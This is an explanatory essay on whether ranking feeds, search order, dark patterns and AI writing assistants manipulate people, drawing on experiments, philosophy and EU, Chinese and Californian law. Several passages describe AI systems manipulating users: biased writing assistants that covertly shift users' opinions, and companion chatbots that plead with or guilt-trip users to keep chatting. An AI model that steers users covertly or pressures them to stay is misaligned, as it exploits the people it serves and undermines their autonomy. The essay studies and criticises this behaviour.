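1. **Collect.** The software gathers posts the user might see, from accounts the user follows and often from others.
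2. **Predict.** For each post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this user is to like it, comment on it, share it or hide it.
3. **Weight.** The software multiplies each probability by a number that reflects how much the company values that response, then adds up the results.
4. **Sort.** The posts with the highest scores go to the top. What the user does next becomes data for later predictions.

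With four possible responses, the score is

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + *w*₄*p*₄

where each *p* is a predicted probability and each *w* is a weight. The tailoring lies entirely in the selection, because the software doesn't rewrite any post.

Suppose a user could see either of two posts about the local water supply. One is a calm report that this year's tests found nothing wrong, and the other is an alarming post about whether the water is poisoning children.

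| Response | Weight | Probability for the calm post | Probability for the alarming post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 10% | 4% |
| Comment | 10 | 1% | 5% |
| Share | 5 | 1% | 3% |
| Hide | −20 | 0.1% | 1% |
| **Total score** | | **0.23** | **0.49** |

The alarming post ranks first, although this user is less likely to like it and ten times as likely to hide it. It ranks first mainly because it attracts comments, which might come from worried parents or from people calling the post nonsense. The formula has no term for fear, and nobody at the company needs to have thought about it. If the company lowered the weight on comments from 10 to 1, the calm post would score higher, 0.14 to 0.04.

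Social media companies choose which user reactions their ranking algorithms favor. When Twitter published part of its ranking code in 2023, a predicted reply had 27 times the weight of a predicted like. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* reports that Facebook designed its early algorithm to increase clicks, likes, comments and time spent on the site, and that people who want attention learn to produce whatever the algorithm rewards.

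Whether real feeds favour alarming posts depends on how people respond to them. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared tweets selected by an engagement-based algorithm with tweets from a chronological feed. Users felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's selection. Ranking for engagement can therefore favour divisive posts, even if hostility doesn't always raise a post's ranking.

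### Hiding emotional posts on Facebook

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

One group saw fewer of their friends' posts with positive words, and another saw fewer with negative words. Each time the feed loaded, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar proportion of posts at random. The researchers then used software to count emotional words in what all these users wrote.

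People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who saw fewer positive posts would use a smaller share of positive words than a randomly chosen person in the control group about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

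Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions can spread through text alone, without a face, a tone of voice or a direct conversation. But they measured words, which are a poor guide to mood. Someone whose friends are mourning may hold back a joke without feeling sadder, and software that counts words will usually count the "happy" in "not happy" as positive. They argued that copying couldn't fully explain the results, because people who saw fewer negative posts also used more positive words. Tact could explain this too, since good news is easier to share when friends don't seem to be having a hard time.

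#### What a tiny effect could mean

The researchers argued that their result mattered because Facebook was so large. They wrote that even their smallest effect, reported as 0.001 standard deviations, would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. The 0.001 looks like a misprint for 0.01, because the test statistic beside it implies an effect about ten times as large. With either figure, the effect on an average person was tiny.

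A large total can make such an effect sound more serious than it is. If 100 million people each write 50 words a day, and one fewer word in every thousand is positive, they write 5 million fewer positive words a day. But each person writes only one fewer positive word every 20 days, and the total doesn't measure whether anybody feels worse.

A small shift in mood could still matter to people who are close to needing help. Suppose that 5% of those 100 million people feel low enough to need help, and that a change in ranking lowers everyone's mood by 0.02 standard deviations. If mood follows a bell curve, the proportion rises to about 5.2%, or roughly 200,000 more people. This calculation assumes that mood changed as much as words did, that it changed equally for everyone and that the change lasted, none of which the experiment tested. The average could also conceal a larger effect on a few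 people, and a company could make a bigger change than hiding some posts for a week.

#### The dispute over consent

The paper stated that all users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the experiment because Facebook had run it for internal purposes.

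After public criticism, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, published an unusual notice, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the American rules on human research, but he was concerned that its methods might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

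Agreeing to use a service that filters posts is different from agreeing to an experiment on one's emotions, and nobody could opt out of an experiment they didn't know about. In Facebook's defense, the company was already choosing which posts people saw and testing changes to the selection. Criticism of the experiment may have discouraged openness. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* states that, as far as its authors know, no major platform has since admitted to a similar manipulation. That could mean companies stopped running such experiments or stopped publishing them.

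### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi and colleagues avoided this problem by asking volunteers to install their browser extension, which also meant they didn't need X's permission. They published the final results in *Science* in November 2025.

A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices or partisan violence. The extension counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. In one experiment, it moved an average of 85 such posts a day lower in the feed of each person in the treatment group. In the other, it added about 11 a day from other participants' feeds.

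The table shows the change in each case, compared with people whose feeds the extension did not alter. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |

The emotional effects seem to have been brief. When people looked back over the week in the final survey, the groups did not differ significantly in the emotions they associated with social media. Calm and excitement did not change even while people were scrolling.

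The change in warmth was still present in that survey, but nobody checked how long it lasted. Piccardi and colleagues compare it with about three years of change in American attitudes toward the other party. That comparison conveys its size but may overstate its importance, since the national trend lasted and this effect may have disappeared within days. The size is also uncertain. For the feed with fewer hostile posts, the effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 4 points, within the margin of error.

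The minority who reported an effect on their experience of X guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that users could not notice the reordering.

### Turning X's algorithm on

The extension imposed a ranking chosen by its designers, while Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the company's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to spend about seven weeks with either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of accounts they followed, and 4,965 people completed the study. Roughly three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. They were assigned a feed at random, so some kept their usual setting and others switched.

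Turning the algorithm on moved people toward conservative positions. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, about 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic one considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Across all questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. The algorithm had no detectable effect on party identification, hostility toward the other party or life satisfaction.

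Turning the algorithm off did not move people back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had changed whom people followed. It showed them more posts by conservative activists, some people began following them, and the activists' posts then appeared in the chronological feed as well. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched.

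This explanation is plausible but not certain, because people had chosen their original setting before the experiment, and those who avoid an algorithm may react to it differently. The researchers allowed for differences in age, education and similar characteristics, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality. The effect also seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, who were already more open to conservative messages.

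### Why the Meta experiments found no political effect

During the 2020 American election, academics and Meta ran experiments with tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports the experiment most like the X study. Some users got a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy posts. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts.

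Their political attitudes didn't detectably change. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that people's attitudes also didn't change when other experiments reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources. These null results are informative because the experiments could have detected average effects much smaller than the one Gauthier and colleagues found.

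The direction of the change may explain part of the contrast. The Meta experiment turned an algorithm off for people who were used to it, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no political effect when they did the same. If the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed, three months without it might not have undone the effect. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked internal documents in 2021, made a similar criticism in an interview reported by Stars and Stripes (2023). She argued that by the autumn of 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups that would have filled their feeds in any case.

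But the direction of the change can't explain the result of Piccardi and colleagues, because their participants already used X's algorithmic feed. The more likely explanation is that they changed only one kind of content, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of those changes may cancel out. Facebook users with a chronological feed saw less incivility, which might have calmed them, but more politics, which might have upset them.

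No experiment on individual feeds can measure how ranking affects what people write. If politicians learn that angry posts reach more people, they may write more of them, and users with chronological feeds will see those posts too. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about the Meta results. Comparing users who have ranked feeds with users who have chronological ones would miss any effect that reached both groups.

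The platforms differed as well. In a commentary quoted by EurekAlert!, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that results from Facebook may not apply to TikTok, and that results from Twitter four years ago may not apply to X today. Across the studies, neither Meta's ranking nor X's measurably affected hostility between the parties over a few weeks or months. The only ranking that did was the researchers' own, which targeted hostile posts.

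### The order of search results

Search results are a simpler case, because researchers can show everyone the same pages and change only their order. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections*, which reports five such experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants used a mock search engine to learn about the candidates in an election. Some saw pages favouring one candidate first, some saw pages favouring the rival first, and others saw a mixture.

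Epstein and Robertson reported that placing pages favouring one candidate higher in the rankings could increase that candidate's support by 20% or more. This is a relative increase, so a rise from 50 supporters to 60 would count as 20%. When the researchers put a page favouring the rival near the top to disguise the bias, participants showed little or no awareness of it.

Most of the American participants were reading about an Australian election, so they had few opinions to begin with. The effect was smaller among Indian voters during a real campaign. Real voters also hear about candidates from friends, television and rival websites, so a search engine would probably influence them less than a mock one influences people with no other information. Still, the ranking changed opinions in these experiments, even though a list of links has no face or persona.

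### Dark patterns

Feeds and search results influence people through what they see, while dark patterns do so through what people have to do, for example by making an offer easy to accept and tedious to refuse. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2019) tested several of these designs on American adults.

The researchers told participants that they were about to enrol them in an identity protection plan that would be free at first and then charge a monthly fee. The plan did not exist. Participants in the control group could click one button to accept or another to decline.

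People in the mild group saw one button that accepted the plan, marked as the recommended choice, and another for "other options". To refuse, they had to choose the other options and then click a statement that they didn't want to protect their data or credit history. The aggressive version added several screens of information about identity theft, each with a forced wait, and then a confusingly worded question about whether they really wanted to decline.

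| Design | Proportion who signed up |
|---|---|
| Plain accept and decline buttons | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% |

The mild version more than doubled sign-ups, and the aggressive version almost quadrupled them. A higher monthly price made no detectable difference. Only the aggressive version annoyed people, so the mild one may be more useful to a company that wants to keep its customers.

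Some of the people who signed up had probably not been persuaded. They may have misread the last question or given up, and neither depends on trusting or liking a machine. The aggressive screens also gave people reasons to fear identity theft, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fear from that of obstruction.

A second experiment tested individual patterns. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing worked best, while messages urging people to act at once did not raise sign-ups. In this setting, hiding the price in small print worked better than sounding like a pushy salesman. American and British consumer regulators have said that such prompts are stronger when combined, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Pattern Research from Lior Strahilevitz and Jamie Luguri*.

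Sceptics reply that people who care about a decision will protect themselves. *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, by Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, examines this argument. Its first experiment supports the sceptics less than one might expect, since people who faced a higher price should have had more reason to be careful. But the participants were filling in a paid survey and never entered a card number, so they might have read more closely if their own money had been at stake.

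### Writing suggestions

Software that completes a user's sentences can contribute an opinion without seeming to express one, because its words are meant to become the user's own. If an email program suggests "I think we should wait", the "I" refers to the person typing.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, set up to argue for one side. Independent judges rated the opinions in the posts, and the writers completed a survey of their attitudes. The assistant's bias affected both what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards.

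The survey answers changed along with the posts, which suggests that some people came to agree with what they had written, or at least wanted to sound consistent. If only the posts had changed, haste could easily explain it, since people in a hurry may accept whatever sentence appears.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested the same idea on other social issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position, and most participants noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

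The researchers also showed some people similar suggestions as fixed text. This had less influence than suggestions that appeared as people wrote, so reading the arguments can't be the whole explanation. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a change that might explain the rest. Writers with an assistant begin to evaluate and elaborate the ideas on the screen instead of searching their memory for ideas. Someone who would have thought of a friend she met online may never do so if the software has already offered her a sentence about bullying.

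*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites experiments in which predictive text with a positive slant led people to write more positive reviews, and reports that longer suggestions may affect opinions more than single words. Its own experiment tested single-word suggestions on 414 people writing short stories. Suggestions that went against gender stereotypes sometimes led to less stereotypical stories, but most stories still followed the stereotypes.

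These studies measured attitudes soon after people wrote a single text, so they can't show whether the change lasts or whether daily use would increase it. They are still some of the clearest evidence that software can influence opinions without seeming to address anyone. If an assistant introduced itself and argued for its position, users would at least know that somebody was trying to convince them.

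### The human voices in a feed

Someone who thinks a machine needs a human-like face or persona could reply that feeds may influence people only because they contain posts by other people, many of whom appear on video with a face and a voice.

The results from X give this reply some support. News outlets produced 27% of posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the algorithmic feed. The share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%, and the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42% to 52%. The algorithm replaced some fairly impersonal material with posts from people who have opinions and followers. If users then formed one-sided relationships with the activists they followed, human-like cues may explain much of the feed's influence on them.

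But even if that reply is right, the machine itself doesn't have to seem human. The same activists were posting on X whichever feed people had, so their appeal can't by itself explain why the two groups ended up with different opinions. The difference came from which posts the software showed. Similarly, a newspaper editor who prints only frightening letters influences readers, even if they never learn the editor's name and the letters are the only source of fear.

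A weaker version of the claim is that influence requires a human voice somewhere, though not necessarily in the machine. The Facebook experiment is compatible with this, because friends wrote the posts. Dark patterns fit it badly, because a forced wait and a misleading button involve no human voice. Search results are a less clear case, because people wrote the pages, but every group could read the same pages and only the order differed.

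None of the feed experiments tested how much the human content mattered. To find out, researchers could show people the same claims either as posts with names and faces or as unsigned headlines, and rank both in the same way. If the ranking changed opinions only when people could see who was speaking, that would strongly support the weaker claim. The evidence on video and text suggests instead that unsigned headlines would have some effect and faces would add to it.

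If faces do make a machine better at frightening or manipulating people, ranking software can use other people's faces without having one of its own. A designer who builds an avatar has to choose a face and manner that will suit most users, while a feed can draw on millions of real people and show each user the ones that user already responds to.

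## Whether influence without a speaker is manipulation

People who call a feed manipulative are usually accusing someone. Saying that one person manipulated another is commonly a moral criticism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes. With a feed it is hard to say whom the accusation is against, which suggests an argument that a feed cannot manipulate anyone:

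1. Manipulation requires an intention.
2. A ranking system has no intentions.
3. Therefore a ranking system does not manipulate.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

### Does manipulation require an intention?

The false missile alert in Hawaii is a good reason to accept the first premise. It led people across the state to believe a missile was coming and to fear a danger that didn't exist. But the agency that sent the alert didn't manipulate them, because it sent it by mistake. If a bad effect on someone's thinking were enough, every honest error that misled someone would count as manipulation, so something about the source of the influence must matter too.

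Manipulation could require something weaker than intention. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes looking at non-accidental influence, a category that could include recommender systems. Suppose a ranking system puts alarming posts first because such posts have held people's attention before. It will keep doing so for as long as alarm holds their attention. The mistaken alert did not come from a pattern like this.

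Another option is to require a weaker form of intention. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a view on which manipulators need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they do it, even if they don't realise that they intend to manipulate. A salesman who will say whatever closes the sale is an example. Carroll and colleagues also note that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

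### Can software have an intention?

There is no good reason to think that a ranking formula wants anything in the ordinary sense. Carroll and colleagues use a weaker sense of intent, in which a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to separate systematic behaviour from chance, and they stress that it isn't a claim about minds or moral status.

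One test for intent, by Henry Ashton, has four conditions. A system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The ranking software that put an alarming post about drinking water above a calm one could have chosen the calm post. It records comments and predicts that the alarming post will get more of them, and comments raise the score. If a prediction counts as foresight, the software intends the comments. It doesn't intend the fear, because it neither predicts nor records fear.

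Carroll and colleagues separate intent from *incentive*. A system has an incentive to change people if changing them would increase the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to its reward and checking whether any path runs through the user's beliefs, moods or preferences.

Software judged on months of use has more to gain from changing its user than software judged only on the next click, because no single recommendation can make someone addicted. Carroll and colleagues point out that platforms have considered long-term measures partly to reduce clickbait, but that these measures could reward slower manipulation that is harder to detect.

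An incentive doesn't prove that manipulation will happen, since the software may never find the strategy that would be rewarded. The incentive may also be harmless. For example, a program that chooses maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe about fractions, because its purpose is to teach them.

### The designer's intention

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion applies only to the software. A forged letter has no intentions either, but the forger can manipulate people with it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as one person's use of information technology to influence another covertly. On this definition, the intention belongs to whoever uses the software.

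This works well for a misleading button, which somebody had to design, but it is harder to apply to a feed. Three companies might run feeds that all favour alarming posts. The first wants frightened users, so it intends the fear. The second wants comments and has never checked what attracts them, so it doesn't intend the fear. The third has found out that alarm attracts comments and has left the setting alone.

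Fear is part of how the third company gets what it wants, even if the company calls it a side effect, because the post gets many of its comments by alarming people. Deaths on a road built by a government are a side effect, since the road would work just as well if nobody died on it. The third company may also be the most realistic of the three, because platforms have deliberately pushed angry posts and clickbait down their rankings, according to Carroll and colleagues, so at least some of them knew what their software was promoting.

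Saying that the software had an intention should not excuse the second company either. A company can be negligent without being manipulative, and Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible for the safety of their systems even when those systems behave unpredictably.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert if its targets are unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which removes options, are both open. On this account, a nutrition label is not manipulative, but putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, though it may be justified.

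Susser and colleagues think manipulation always harms autonomy, a person's capacity to make their own decisions. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues in response that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers need to test whether a technology reduces autonomy rather than settle the question by definition.

In *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), the philosopher Robert Noggle describes manipulation as a way of getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Honest persuasion does that too, but on the account Noggle first gave in 1996, a manipulator tries to lead someone astray, for example into a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. This need not be hidden, since someone can recognise a guilt trip and still feel guilty.

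In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk also argues that manipulation can be open, and defines it as careless influence. The manipulator wants a particular response from people and doesn't care whether the method shows them any reasons for it. Suppose a doctor shows a smoker a scan of his lungs. If she chose the scan because it lets him see why he should stop smoking, she isn't manipulating him. If she would just as readily have used a fake scan or burst into tears, she is careless in Klenk's sense, even though the scan is real.

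Carroll and colleagues assess AI systems by incentive, intent, covertness and harm rather than by a single definition of manipulation, and they think covertness is probably necessary for it. Harm is difficult to judge because it depends on the comparison: a feed might be harmful compared with a chronological one but not compared with a competitor's.

A newer definition does not require intention. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users toward an objective hidden from them. It is unclear how hidden a feed's objective is, since most people know roughly that social media companies want their attention.

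### Four cases

The table applies the four accounts to a true flood alert, a ranking system that favours alarming posts because they hold attention, a dark pattern, and a companion chatbot that pleads with a user to stay. The verdicts follow from the definitions and are not the philosophers' own judgements of these cases.

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty mental states | Carelessness | Four dimensions |
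|---|---|---|---|---|
| True flood alert | No, because it is open | No, because the fear fits the danger | No, because it gives people a reason to leave | No covertness or harm |
| Ranking that favours alarm | Only if people at the company intend it | Only if somebody intends misplaced fear | Yes, if an aim without a conscious intention is enough | Incentive and covertness, but disputed intent and harm |
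| Dark pattern | Yes for a trick question, no for a forced wait | Yes for a trick question, doubtful for a forced wait | Yes for both | Intent usually belongs to a human designer |
| Pleading chatbot | Not if the user sees what the plea is doing | Yes, if somebody intends the misplaced guilt | Yes, on the same condition as for ranking | Incentive if training rewards longer chats, but little covertness |

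On all four accounts, the flood alert is not manipulation, however frightened people are. The accounts differ on dark patterns because the term covers different designs. A confusing question about whether someone wants to decline an offer works because people misunderstand it. A forced wait is annoying but visible, and Susser and colleagues accept that some dark patterns openly inconvenience people without manipulating them.

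Chatbots that plead with users to stay are a problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at covert guilt-tripping. But in the farewell experiments, pleas kept people chatting for longer, and other people who read similar replies recognised them as manipulative. A tactic can apparently work even when it is easy to recognise. Susser and colleagues could answer that something else is hidden, such as the company's interest in longer conversations.

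The two accounts that require an intention don't fit a plea that nobody planned. The chatbot might have learned to plead from novels in its training data, or from training that rewarded longer chats. Klenk's account fits this case more easily, but it may be too broad. A supermarket that bakes bread near the entrance because the smell increases sales is also indifferent to whether the smell gives anyone a reason to buy the bread, yet many people would hesitate to call that manipulation.

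The most convincing answer is that the ranking system's influence, unlike the mistaken alert's, isn't accidental, and that the blame falls on people who know what the software is doing and let it continue. Whether the second company, which didn't know what its software was doing, counts as manipulative depends partly on how we define the word.

None of the accounts requires a speaker, a face or a persona. On the hidden-influence account, a persona can even make manipulation harder, because people can see that a character is trying to influence them, while few notice that somebody has reordered their feed. If the reordered feed does not count as manipulation, that is because nobody intended its effect.

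### Laws that depend on human-likeness

Legislators can avoid much of this dispute by choosing what triggers a rule. Some rules apply when a machine seems human or talks to people, and others when a design uses a certain technique or has a certain effect.

| Rule | Main trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's measures on human-like interaction services | Simulated personality and emotional interaction | In force since 15 July 2026 |
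| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | Human-like chatbots that can sustain a relationship | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Direct interaction with people | Duty to disclose applies since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative techniques and significant harm | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Interface design and recommender systems on online platforms | Applies fully since 17 February 2024 |
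| EU Digital Fairness Act | Manipulative and addictive design by traders | Proposed on 11 November 2026 |

China's draft rules of December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users through text, pictures, audio or video, so a text chatbot with no face fell within them. The draft required providers to tell people they were dealing with AI, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. The last requirement addresses chatbots that plead with users to stay. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the final rules approached.

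California's law requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging heavier use, but legislators removed that part. The remaining law does little to stop a chatbot from begging an adult to stay if the adult knows it is a machine.

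Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Judging by the disclosure experiments, the disclosure will put some people off but often won't make those who stay much harder to persuade.

Such rules don't cover feeds, search rankings and sign-up forms, which don't pretend to be anyone. They can also fail to cover plain chatbots with hidden aims. California's definition excludes bots used only for customer service, so a shop's assistant could steer customers toward a bad purchase without falling under the law. A friendly chatbot that harms nobody still has to comply.

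### Laws that depend on technique or effect

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability in harmful ways.

The article treats intention awkwardly. It requires techniques to be "purposefully" manipulative unless they are subliminal or deceptive, but the distortion can be either the objective or only the effect. Under the Act's introductory text, nobody needs to have intended the significant harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the Act was adopted, suggested a reading of "purposefully" that could cover software. This reading would distinguish systematic manipulation from chance effects, without requiring the system to reason as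 a human does.

Article 5's requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm to a person's reasoning process from a harmful outcome, and note that Article 5 depends on the outcome. They also warn that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society. A feed that makes millions of people slightly colder toward their political opponents might do serious damage without significantly harming any identifiable person. Article 5 also covers only AI systems, so it doesn't apply to a misleading button designed by hand.

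The Digital Services Act applies more directly to the feed. Article 25 forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to decide freely, and the Act's introductory text describes dark patterns as impairing choice "either on purpose or in effect". This conflicts with the first premise of the intention argument, at least for interfaces. Platforms must also explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. The largest ones must assess and reduce serious risks to public debate and mental well-being, and offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user.

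Infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations don't need a persona. In July 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that these features on Facebook and Instagram may breach the Act, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*.

The right to choose another feed may achieve less than intended, since people's political views did not shift back when Gauthier and colleagues turned X's algorithm off. The Act applies to platforms that spread users' content to the public, so Article 25 probably doesn't cover a private conversation with a companion chatbot or an ordinary retailer's own website. Existing EU law on unfair commercial practices does cover the retailer.

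### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act would replace that law on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It is still a proposal. As of 4 December 2026, it had yet to go through the EU's legislative procedure, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), so the European Parliament and the member states may change it.

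Article 10 would ban all traders who deal with consumers from using manipulative interfaces, and would list designs that are always unfair. One is shaming people who decline. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026) gives the example "We're sad to see you go", which a chatbot might also write to a departing user. The proposal would also make clear that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision, as *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains. An authority could therefore object to a plea that kept someone chatting even if it sold them nothing.

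Article 17 deals with addictive design. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and another on protecting children are the first EU legislative texts to use that term in their operative provisions. *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (Legal 500, 2026) lists four kinds of feature that adults would be able to switch off: uninterrupted play, notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, rewards for frequent use, and features that simulate personal relationships. The proposal therefore covers both kinds of trigger, since only the last of these features requires a human-like cue.

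Some members of the European Parliament object that an off switch leaves the burden on users. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, called choosing an opt-out a "historic mistake", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, and the Social Democrats want addictive features off until a user turns them on. The dark-pattern experiments, in which mild changes to a sign-up form had a large effect, support the critics. Many people would probably never find a switch deep in a settings menu. But some adults want autoplay or a companion that remembers their birthday, and an off switch lets them keep these features.

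A breach of the rules on addictive design would be unfair in itself, according to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*, so an authority would not have to show that it distorted anyone's decision. This avoids arguments about intention and effect, but only for features that the law describes, and the four in Article 17 don't include the order of posts. To act against a feed that favours alarming posts, an authority would probably have to rely on the general ban in Article 10 and show that the ranking was likely to manipulate consumers or distort their behaviour. A political campaign that sells nothing would probably not count as a trader.

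Proof would also be difficult. Carroll and colleagues describe a concern that companies that personalise everything may be unable to monitor or reconstruct what each person saw. William Fry reports that, under the proposal, courts and authorities could order traders to hand over evidence about how their interfaces work and what effect they have. For a feed, that would help only if the company had kept records of what each person saw.
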